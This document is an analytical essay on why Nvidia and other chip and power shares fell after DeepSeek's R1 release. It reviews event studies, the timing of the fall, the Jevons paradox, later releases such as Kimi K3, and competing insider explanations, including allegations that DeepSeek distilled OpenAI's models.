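Companies that supply computing power lost the most. The Standard's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff* reported that the Philadelphia semiconductor index had its largest one-day fall since March 2020. Some power companies fell even further than Nvidia, because investors had bought their shares hoping data centres would need a lot of electricity. Hansen and Alpert (2025), in *AI Stock Rout*, listed losses of more than 28% for Vistra, 21.5% for GE Vernova and 20.8% for Constellation Energy. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell only 1.5%.

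| Company or index | 27 January | 28 January |
|---|---|---|
| Marvell (chips) | −19.1% | +3.5% |
| Broadcom (chips) | −17.4% | +2.6% |
| Nvidia (chips) | −17.0% | +8.9% |
| Oracle (data centres and software) | −13.8% | +3.6% |
| SOX | −9.2% | +1.1% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | +2.9% |
| Meta | +1.9% | +2.2% |
| Apple | +3.3% | +3.7% |

On Tuesday, Nvidia regained about 44% of its loss, but the SOX chip index regained only about a ninth of its own, so investors had not changed their minds overnight about the rest of the chip industry. Small investors favoured Nvidia and bought a record net $562.2 million of its shares on Monday, according to Nukta (2025).

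### How an event study works

An event study estimates how far a piece of news moved share prices beyond their expected movement. The researcher first uses earlier trading days to work out how a company's shares usually move with the market. In the simplest version, the expected return on a given day is

α + β × (market return)

Here β measures how strongly the shares follow the market, and α is their average return when the market doesn't move. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Researchers usually add up abnormal returns over several days, in case investors react slowly, and check whether the total is larger than ordinary ups and downs would produce.

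Suppose Nvidia's β was 2 and its α close to zero. The market fell 1.5% on 27 January, so Nvidia's expected return was −3% and its abnormal return was −14%. The abnormal return understates the effect of the news, because Nvidia is such a large part of the market that its own fall pulled the index down.

The method needs a date on which the news arrived, and it works badly if other important news arrived at the same time. The date should be chosen without using share prices, because picking 27 January on the grounds that Nvidia fell that day guarantees a large effect without showing what caused it.

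### Timing as a test

Nvidia's closing prices, mostly from the data site StatMuse, show little sign of an early reaction to DeepSeek:

| Date | What had happened | Nvidia's closing price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | DeepSeek had published V3's cost a week earlier | $138.31 |
| 6 January | No DeepSeek news | $149.43 |
| 7 January | No DeepSeek news | $140.14 |
| 17 January | Last trading day before R1 | $137.71 |
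| 24 January | Fourth trading day after R1 | $142.62 |
| 27 January | DeepSeek's app had reached first place the day before | $118.38 |

On 6 January, eleven days after the V3 report, Nvidia's shares were worth more than they were just before the sell-off. They fell 6.2% the next day, just after the company's chief executive gave a keynote speech at a trade show, which shows that they can move a lot for reasons unrelated to DeepSeek. In the four trading days after R1 came out, the shares rose 3.6%.

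Nvidia's shares opened in New York on Monday at $124.75, according to StatMuse, so about three-quarters of the day's loss had occurred before trading began there. The selling had started in Asia and moved through Europe. Whatever changed investors' minds had reached most of them over the weekend.

DeepSeek's app climbed to the top of Apple's American store that weekend, and a 12,000-word essay that argued for betting against Nvidia's shares went viral. Jeffrey Emanuel, a blogger, had posted it on Friday 24 January, and 35 people read it the next day. Two well-known investors then shared it with their 1.8 million and 2.6 million followers, according to a MarketWatch story quoted in Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*. DeepSeek was only part of Emanuel's argument, as Axios' *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* (2025) pointed out, so some readers may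 have sold for his other reasons.

These dates make it unlikely that investors reacted to V3's cost when DeepSeek published it. If they did react to the cost, they must have learned of it, or begun to believe it, a month later. R1's capability is a slightly better explanation, but Nvidia's shares rose over the first four trading days after R1's release.

V3's low cost and R1's performance together are a more plausible explanation. The low cost may have seemed unimportant until R1 showed that DeepSeek could turn the same base model into a rival to o1. Investors could have known both facts from 20 January, which leaves a delay of seven days to explain rather than 32.

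Some of the remaining delay may have been sensible caution. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that prices moved only after figures on the app's use and outside analyses of the model had circulated. But these could confirm only that R1 was good and popular. Nobody outside DeepSeek had verified what the model cost, and on Tuesday, after the sell-off, the president of an American brokerage told reporters that investors were now asking for proof.

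Investors' late attention to DeepSeek therefore best explains the date of the sell-off. But shares in chip and power companies fell while Apple's rose, so investors must also have believed that cheaper models would reduce spending on data centres.

### Other news that week

The week's other news makes any exact estimate doubtful. Large technology companies were about to report earnings, and the Federal Reserve was due to announce its interest rate decision on Wednesday, as Quartz noted. Donald Trump had become president on the day of R1's release, and investors were worried about tariffs.

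Stargate, a $500 billion American data-centre project announced the week before the sell-off, makes these share prices harder to interpret than any other news does. It gave investors a reason to buy shares in chip and cloud companies just after R1 came out, so it may have hidden an early negative reaction to DeepSeek. It also raised some share prices, which then had further to fall. *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025) reported that Oracle, one of Stargate's main investors, was down roughly 15% on Monday afternoon.

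None of this explains why Nvidia's shares fell 17% on a single Monday. The earnings reports and the Federal Reserve's decision came later in the week, and tariffs would not have hurt Vistra many times more than the average company.

### Companies that use AI

If DeepSeek made AI cheaper, companies that buy AI should have gained. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) tested this on 3,474 listed American companies, excluding AI developers and hardware makers. Zhao, a researcher at Singapore Management University, searched transcripts of their 2023 and 2024 earnings calls for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model", and classed the 733 companies that had used such a term at least once as highly exposed to generative AI.

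From 21 to 28 January, the highly exposed companies earned abnormal returns about 1.2 percentage points higher than the rest, after adjustments for industry, size, profitability and other characteristics. Zhao found no such difference in the six trading days before R1's release, or when sorting companies by how often they discussed tariffs. The AI developers and hardware makers averaged an abnormal return of −4.6%.

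Zhao multiplied the 1.2% by the exposed companies' combined market value of $16.7 trillion to estimate a gain of about $200 billion. That is probably too high, because the 1.2% is an average that weights all companies equally, and Zhao found a stronger effect among smaller ones. The 1.2% is also a gain relative to other companies, so it doesn't necessarily represent new wealth.

Another problem is that the window includes the Stargate announcement, the sell-off and Tuesday's rebound. Exposed companies continued to outperform the others for a month. Zhao took this as evidence that investors had not overreacted, but these companies may have done well for reasons unrelated to DeepSeek.

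Zhao's result still makes it less likely that investors sold because they were frightened of everything connected with AI. If they had been, the companies that talked most about using AI should have fallen too.

### Studies that average over many releases

Other researchers have averaged over many model releases, because a single event can coincide with something else that moves share prices. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured how closely each American company's shares followed growth in the use of AI on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to more than 400 models. They compared the 20% of companies whose shares followed it most closely with the 20% whose shares followed it least.

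The first group did better by 1.7% from the release day to five trading days later, across 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. After adjusting for other known influences on returns, the difference was 0.9%, which is only weakly significant. Borri and colleagues do not give a separate estimate for DeepSeek, and the companies they count as exposed are not mainly chipmakers. AMD, which competes with Nvidia, is among the companies whose shares tended to fall when AI use grew quickly.

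Borri and colleagues' list of dates is more useful here than their average. It gives 27 December for V3, 20 January for R1 and 27 January for R1's "market recognition". They treated the last two as one event and dated it to the release. This avoids choosing a date because prices moved on it, but it makes R1's effect depend heavily on the length of the window. A window of two trading days ends on 22 January and misses the sell-off, while their longer one ends on 28 January and includes both the fall and the rebound. For V3, the longer window ends on 6 January, the day Nvidia closed at $149.43.

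Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 47 AI model releases between late 2022 and 2025, of which 23 had open weights. The clearest effect was on 30-year American government bonds, whose interest rates fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. Shares of American technology companies may have done worse around open releases, but the results were too noisy to be sure. V3 and R1 came out about 15 trading days apart, so most of the days Björkegren counted after V3 also count as days before R1. He had to assume that the effects of the two releases add together.

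Among the open models, Björkegren found no meaningful difference in how bonds reacted to releases from Chinese and other developers. This is weak evidence that investors cared more about the release of a free model than about where it came from, though bond reactions may be a poor measure of investors' beliefs about Chinese competition.

### Whether cheaper AI raises demand for chips

Many investors who sold on 27 January assumed that if DeepSeek needed fewer chips, everyone would buy fewer. Others immediately argued that cheaper AI would increase demand. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

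Whether it applies depends on how much more people use something when its price falls. Demand for chips grows only if use rises by a larger factor than efficiency. If a task needs a tenth of the computing power and people do five times as many tasks, demand for chips halves. If they do twenty times as many, it doubles.

Several professionals expected this in January 2025. The hedge fund manager Steven Cohen told a conference on the Tuesday that DeepSeek was "actually bullish" because it would speed up the adoption of AI. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, had already doubted on Monday evening that DeepSeek was as dangerous to Nvidia as many assumed. Confino (2025), in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*, reported a general view that the market had overreacted. Many of the people who said so earned their living from rising technology shares, but some gave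 reasons that others could check. Brian Colello, an analyst at Morningstar, argued that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, so companies would use any savings to do more with the chips they could get. He kept his estimate of Nvidia's fair value at $130 a share. By that estimate, the shares were overpriced on Friday and underpriced on Monday. They closed on Tuesday at $128.99.

Later figures support the optimists. Taboga reports that Nvidia took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion in the same months a year later. Weekly use on OpenRouter grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The four leading American labs' share fell from 64% to 23%, but use of their closed models grew almost fortyfold.

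The evidence doesn't fully support Taboga's description of this as the Jevons paradox in practice. Chip sales might have grown as much or more without R1. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use and attracts mostly developers, so its growth may not be typical. Direct estimates of how users respond to prices are also inconclusive. An earlier study of OpenRouter found that a 10% price cut raised a model's use by about 12%, enough for total spending to rise slightly. But Borri and colleagues found no significant effect when they repeated the most demanding version of the calculation with more detailed data. Both studies measured short-run choices between models and providers, whereas the Jevons argument is about total use over several years.

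The figures do rule out the strongest fear of January 2025, that efficient models would soon make demand for chips shrink.

### DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

Investors had two later chances to repeat the sell-off. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, markets shrugged. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, and share prices fell again. Taboga compared the reactions to R1 and K3:

| Company or index | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
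|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu | Not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |

These are plain price changes, not abnormal returns, and Taboga warns against treating them as effects of the two models. He measured from the close on the first day to the close on the last, so the January figures cover one trading day and the July figures two. In July, investors were also lowering their valuations of chip companies generally, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again.

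Taboga's explanation is that investors learned different things from the two releases. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, which suggested that AI might need far less computing power. K3 cost $15, half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used so many tokens that running a standard set of tests on it was only 29% cheaper. It ranked third in the world on those tests. Investors learned that frontier models had one more supplier at roughly the usual price, which was worst for companies that sold similar models and little else. Zhipu had offered the highest-scoring open model until K3 came out. Alibaba and Tencent also develop open models, but they have other large businesses, and their shares hardly moved.

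Zhipu and MiniMax had no listed shares in January 2025, which weakens the comparison, since R1 might have hurt them just as badly. The share prices of companies that were listed both times still support Taboga. In January Nvidia's shares did 19 percentage points worse than those of Meta, which develops its own models, and in July they did slightly better than Meta's.

Investors reacted to K3 almost immediately but took a week to react to R1, which suggests that they now followed Chinese releases closely. They had also seen Nvidia's sales grow for a year and a half after R1, so they had less reason to expect a good Chinese model to hurt those sales.

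V4 is an imperfect test of whether investors had learned from R1. Both models came from DeepSeek and had open weights, but CAISI estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas R1 had come close to OpenAI's best released model. Investors may have ignored V4 because they had become wiser, or because there was little new in it. No Chinese release since R1 has combined near-frontier ability with so large a fall in cost, so nobody knows how investors would react to another R1.

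### What a share price mixes together

Nvidia's share price on 27 January depended on investors' beliefs about Chinese labs, future demand for chips and what other investors would do. An investor who had always thought highly of Chinese engineers could have sold because R1 seemed to need few chips. So could one who still thought China was two years behind, if they expected American labs to copy DeepSeek's methods.

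If investors had mainly been raising their opinion of Chinese labs, shares in American companies that develop AI models should have fallen and shares in Chinese ones should have risen. Alphabet and Microsoft did fall, while Alibaba gained 2.9% and Tencent 1.4%, but these moves were small next to Nvidia's, and Meta and Amazon rose. Share prices for OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek would have been the best evidence, but none of the three was publicly listed.

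Some people sold for reasons that had little to do with China or chips. A dealer at a large Japanese brokerage told Dataconomy (2025) that clients were using DeepSeek as "an excuse to lock in profits" on shares that had done well. An investor who thought the news unimportant could also sell, expecting others to do the same, and buy back later at a lower price.

The size of the loss also says little about how much investors changed their minds, because Nvidia's shares were so expensive. Before the sell-off they cost nearly 60 times the company's annual earnings, compared with 22 times for the S&P 500. In a simple model in which a company pays out all its earnings and grows at a constant rate forever,

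price ÷ earnings = 1 / (r − g)

where r is the yearly return that investors demand and g is the growth rate they expect. At 60 times earnings, r − g is 1.67%. A 17% fall in the price raises it to 2.01%, which means that investors expected growth to be slower by about a third of a percentage point a year. The same change would have taken only about 7% off a company priced at 22 times earnings. Real companies do not grow at a constant rate forever, but the model shows how a modest change in expectations could have cost Nvidia $589 billion.

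## How insiders explained the surprise afterwards

In the months after the sell-off, executives, analysts and journalists variously attributed the surprise to neglect of public information, something new in R1, Western prejudice, copying from OpenAI, or R1's visible reasoning. Several of these explanations could be true at once. Copying might explain how DeepSeek built a good model, but not why so few people had heard of the company.

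### Public information that few had read

Amodei wrote a few days after the sell-off that V3 was "the real innovation" and should have made people take notice a month earlier. He added that Anthropic had certainly noticed. Patel and colleagues thought the American public had swung from indifference to "obsessive hype".

SemiAnalysis sells research, so it gains from a reputation for seeing things early, but its May 2024 post on V2 shows that it did notice DeepSeek early. Amodei didn't cite any such record. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, was reading DeepSeek's papers that same month, as his newsletter shows. This makes Amodei's claim believable, but it doesn't show what the company thought of V3 in December.

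Amodei considered V3's cost normal, so he thought people had missed a new competitor rather than a change in the economics of AI. He called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". This explanation suited his case for export controls because, under it, DeepSeek was a serious rival and chips were as important as ever.

Neglect explains the late reaction to V3's cost well, but it is a weaker explanation for R1 because readers could learn little from DeepSeek's earlier papers about how good a reasoning model the company could build. Some people who had paid close attention were also wrong. Ding, who had studied Chinese AI for years, told Gordon (2025) in *How DeepSeek erased Silicon Valley's AI lead*, "A lot of us, including myself, got this wrong".

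### Whether R1 was the real advance

R1 came out only four months after o1-preview, which impressed even Patel and colleagues, who thought DeepSeek was overhyped. They said DeepSeek could move this fast because reasoning models were new. Pretraining had become expensive and hard to improve, while reinforcement learning on an existing model still brought large gains for little money. They expected the gaps between labs to grow again as the easy gains ran out.

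Amodei considered R1 "much less interesting" than V3 as innovation or engineering. He thought it essentially replicated o1 and that, for the time being, any company with a strong pretrained model could do the same.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a competition for new ideas in AI, took nearly the opposite view. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) calls R1-Zero, the experimental model that DeepSeek trained without worked examples, more important than R1 itself. The foundation had tested both on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles that are hard to solve from memory:

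| Model | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 14% | $0.11 |
| R1 | 15.8% | $0.06 |
| o1, low effort | 20.5% | $0.43 |
| o1, medium effort | 31% | $0.79 |
| o1, high effort | 35% | $1.31 |

R1-Zero did almost as well as R1 on these puzzles, so the worked examples had added little to R1's score. ARC Prize concluded that developers don't need human experts to write out chains of thought in subjects where a program can check the answer. If so, they could keep improving models in those subjects by adding computing power. Human examples still seemed necessary for reasoning across a wide range of subjects.

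DeepSeek's later results support this. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that they skipped the examples because they suspected human ways of reasoning might limit the model. R1-Zero scored higher than the finished R1 on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1% to 78.8%) and on graduate-level science (75.8% to 71.5%), but much lower on a test of editing code (12.2% to 53.3%).

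In *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, one reader found it strange that he never mentioned R1-Zero. The reader asked whether the big labs already knew what R1-Zero had shown or Amodei was playing it down. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI has not published how it trained o1. Most other researchers may have learned a great deal from R1-Zero even if Anthropic learned very little. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models might have been inspired by R1 in some way.

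Neither side was neutral. Amodei ran a competing lab, and ARC Prize had long campaigned against the idea that bigger pretraining runs would lead to human-level AI, so R1-Zero was welcome news to it.

R1-Zero can hardly explain the public's surprise, though. ARC Prize had trouble finding companies that hosted it, and the millions who downloaded DeepSeek's app were not using it. The foundation's scores also only partly support the claim that R1 had caught up with o1. R1 came fairly close to o1's lowest setting at about a seventh of the cost, but o1 scored more than twice as high as R1 when it could reason for longer.

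### The visible chain of thought

In a footnote, Amodei wrote that he suspected R1 drew so much attention largely because it was the first model to show users its reasoning, which he considered an interface choice unrelated to the model's ability. This explanation was convenient for a competitor because it credited DeepSeek with good presentation.

DeepSeek's November preview had shown its reasoning before R1 did, but on 25 December the company's website got only about 4% as many visits as it would a month later. Visible reasoning may have helped R1 spread once people were trying it, but it had not been enough to attract them.

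In March 2025, Kai-Fu Lee told Reuters, in an interview that The Standard republished, that DeepSeek had worked out the chain of thought with a new way of doing reinforcement learning. OpenAI had hidden most of o1's reasoning from users, so DeepSeek had to find its own way to produce something similar. Lee thought this meant that China was either learning quickly or perhaps already even more innovative.

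### Prejudice

Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist who covers Asian technology, blamed American arrogance. In a column that Advisor Perspectives republished the week of the sell-off, she argued that Silicon Valley's belief in its own exceptional talent rested on xenophobia, and that an "entrenched bias that China just copies" had left it unprepared. Her counterexample was TikTok, which American companies had to imitate.

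Thorbecke, who had no obvious financial stake in the question, also mentioned less sinister causes. Few Americans read Chinese or use Chinese social media, and fewer foreign reporters now work in China. Chinese founders have kept a low profile since the government's crackdown on technology companies.

Westerners who doubted Chinese AI labs were not necessarily prejudiced, since many Chinese people had the same doubts. Reuters noted that until DeepSeek's breakthrough, many of China's own technology leaders said they were far behind. Wang Qian, a Chinese founder quoted in Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*, recalled that two or three years earlier people constantly asked whether China had enough talent and whether the company should be in the United States instead.

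Prejudice against China cannot explain why the public also overlooked American advances. ARC Prize verified that an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% to 88% on its puzzles, compared with GPT-4o's 5%, and complained that the mainstream press had largely ignored the result.

Prejudice could still have made people quicker to believe Chinese modesty than Chinese success. A fair test would compare how the same analysts treated equally well-documented claims from Chinese labs and from, say, the French company Mistral. Thorbecke's column doesn't make this comparison. Her best evidence is how readily some people dismissed R1 as a copy once Microsoft began looking into whether DeepSeek had used OpenAI's data. She found OpenAI's complaint ironic because OpenAI had trained its own models on other people's writing. That is a fair point about hypocrisy, but it doesn't settle whether DeepSeek used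 OpenAI's data.

### Copying from OpenAI

OpenAI and Microsoft started their investigation shortly after R1's release, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Patel and colleagues also thought some of DeepSeek's training data seemed to come from OpenAI.

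People who made this accusation meant different things by it. DeepSeek admits only the mildest version, that V3's web data happened to include some of OpenAI's output. A more serious version is that DeepSeek collected such text deliberately, and a still more serious one is that R1 learned to reason by imitating o1.

DeepSeek denied the last of these when *Nature*'s referees raised it, saying that R1 had not copied reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. By its account, R1-Zero wrote the first examples, and human annotators and V3 made them more readable. Sun found the denial as convincing as a publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the paper and works at the AI company Hugging Face, was not completely sure, but thought other labs' attempts to replicate R1 showed that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples. DeepSeek also could not have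 collected o1's hidden reasoning through the normal service. But outsiders cannot check DeepSeek's account because it has not released its training data.

OpenAI gave more details on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the House committee on competition with China. In the main claims quoted in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees reaching its models through outside services that hid where the requests came from. It also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the models' answers automatically. Bloomberg added that OpenAI had found networks of unauthorised resellers. DeepSeek and High-Flyer did not immediately reply to Reuters.

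This is more specific than anything from January 2025, but it mostly concerns what DeepSeek did later. OpenAI was warning about the training of R1's successor. DeepSeek employees who collected OpenAI's answers in 2025 may also have done so in 2024, but the conduct OpenAI described does not show this. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to complain, because DeepSeek gives away models that compete with OpenAI's subscriptions. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI (2025) had already presented itself as part of America's defence against a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

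Others soon made similar accusations. In Senate testimony in April 2026, Toner (2026) cited Google's and Anthropic's reports on distillation, as well as OpenAI's. That month Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign actors, especially in China, of distillation on an industrial scale, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. He warned that the resulting models could seem comparable to American ones on select benchmarks.

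Politicians and advocates often treated these reports as a settled account of R1. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, said Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". Mahmood (2026), in testimony to the same committee, called R1 the product of the first widely publicised distillation attack and noted that DeepSeek had described using external data, though such data can come from many places besides OpenAI.

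The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, drew another doubtful conclusion in *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), which treats distillation as contradicting DeepSeek's low reported training costs. Distillation would help explain those costs, because good answers from someone else's model would have made DeepSeek's own GPU-hours more productive. The reported figure would still be correct, but another lab could not have got the same result for the same money without a stronger model to learn from.

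There is fairly good evidence that DeepSeek employees were trying to extract answers from American models by 2026, though OpenAI's logs remain private. The evidence that R1 got its reasoning ability that way is weak. Even if it did, people who put China two or three years behind were wrong about what Chinese labs could release. Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, was well known in 2024, so a careful forecaster would have allowed for it.

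### New estimates of the lag

In his March 2025 interview, Lee said China had been six to nine months behind "in everything" but was now probably three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in a few areas, such as infrastructure software. That was a reasonable estimate for R1, which lagged by between one and a half and just over four months, based on Epoch AI's scores.

Some people went much further. Gordon's article, published the same month, had a headline about DeepSeek erasing Silicon Valley's lead. Triolo, who had been one of the better forecasters in 2024, said in the article that DeepSeek could "single handedly jump-start" the Chinese economy. But OpenAI had already announced o3, which Patel and colleagues considered significantly better than R1.

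American competitors estimated longer lags. In May 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the excitement about DeepSeek "perhaps a bit overblown" and put its new model six to eight months behind, according to Benzinga's *Jeff Bezos-Backed Anthropic Co-Founder Says DeepSeek Hype Is 'Overblown'*. In his written answers to Congress that September, *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), he put the May update of R1 about six months behind in most areas Anthropic had tested. He blamed a chip shortage for DeepSeek's slow progress since R1.

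Clark was arguing for stricter export controls, but it is hard to say which way this would have biased him. In the same document, he used a short lag to make the controls look urgent and a growing lag to make them look effective.

The most pessimistic estimates came from China. Several leading Chinese developers met in Beijing on 10 January 2026, and ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translated much of what they said. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, warned that the gap with the United States "might still be widening". He said that Chinese labs led in open models but most American models were closed, so success with open models made the Chinese feel better than they should.

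The moderator then asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said 20% and called that very optimistic. He thought the United States might have ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. He said American labs used much of theirs for research on the next generation of models, while Alibaba needed most of its computing power to serve customers. Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, thought the chances were quite high. He said China could reproduce almost anything once someone had shown it worked, but had too few people willing to try unproven ideas.

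Western readers heard mostly from the pessimists. *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, Liu's analysis for CNN, opened with Lin's answer, quoted as "below 20 percent", and left Yao until the end. Lin's figure was also easy to misread as a judgement of how far behind China was, even though a country could stay three months behind for five years and never have the leading company.

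Tang and Lin may have been too modest, as Tsai had been in 2024. Both also had reasons to stress their difficulties, since Chinese labs wanted more chips and money. But later evidence mostly supported them. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in April 2026, and its research showed the gap widening, according to *DeepSeek Is Running Three AI Races at Once* (Thorbecke, 2026). In May Amodei put Chinese models six to twelve months behind, according to Newsquawk's *Anthropic CEO says revenue grew '80x' in Q1 on an annualized basis*. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* (2026) describes his company's renewed lobbying that month. Even Liang reportedly told investors in July that America would stay ahead in capability for now. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* discusses the leaked minutes that recorded his remarks.

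Some journalists and investors went from underestimating Chinese labs to overestimating them, but most insiders who gave numbers did not. The insiders' estimates of the Chinese labs' lag ranged from three to twelve months, and none returned to the two or three years that had been common in early 2024.

### Why later recollections are weak evidence

People who know how events turned out find it hard to remember how uncertain they once looked. Lee and Clark gave very different accounts of the lag before R1. Lee remembered six to nine months, which matches what he said in September 2024. Clark told Congress that R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to six. Eighteen months is longer than any lag that Epoch AI reports, though Anthropic's tests covered dangerous abilities such as hacking, where the lag may have been longer. Because the two accounts start from such different lags,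 R1 looks like a huge leap in Clark's and a modest step in Lee's.

Insiders' accounts distorted even facts that anyone could look up. Clark wrote in September 2025 that Liang had admitted "earlier this year" to a fourfold disadvantage in computing power. Liang made that remark in July 2024, and it was about efficiency. Clark described it correctly elsewhere in the same answers.

Journalists also tend to seek out people who turned out to be right, which makes foresight seem more common than it was. In the same article where Ding admitted his mistake, Gordon wrote that few long-term observers of China's economy were surprised by DeepSeek.

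Ding had nothing to gain from that admission, so it is more believable than a claim to have known all along. But it may be too harsh, since V3 arrived within the catch-up time his 2023 estimate implied.
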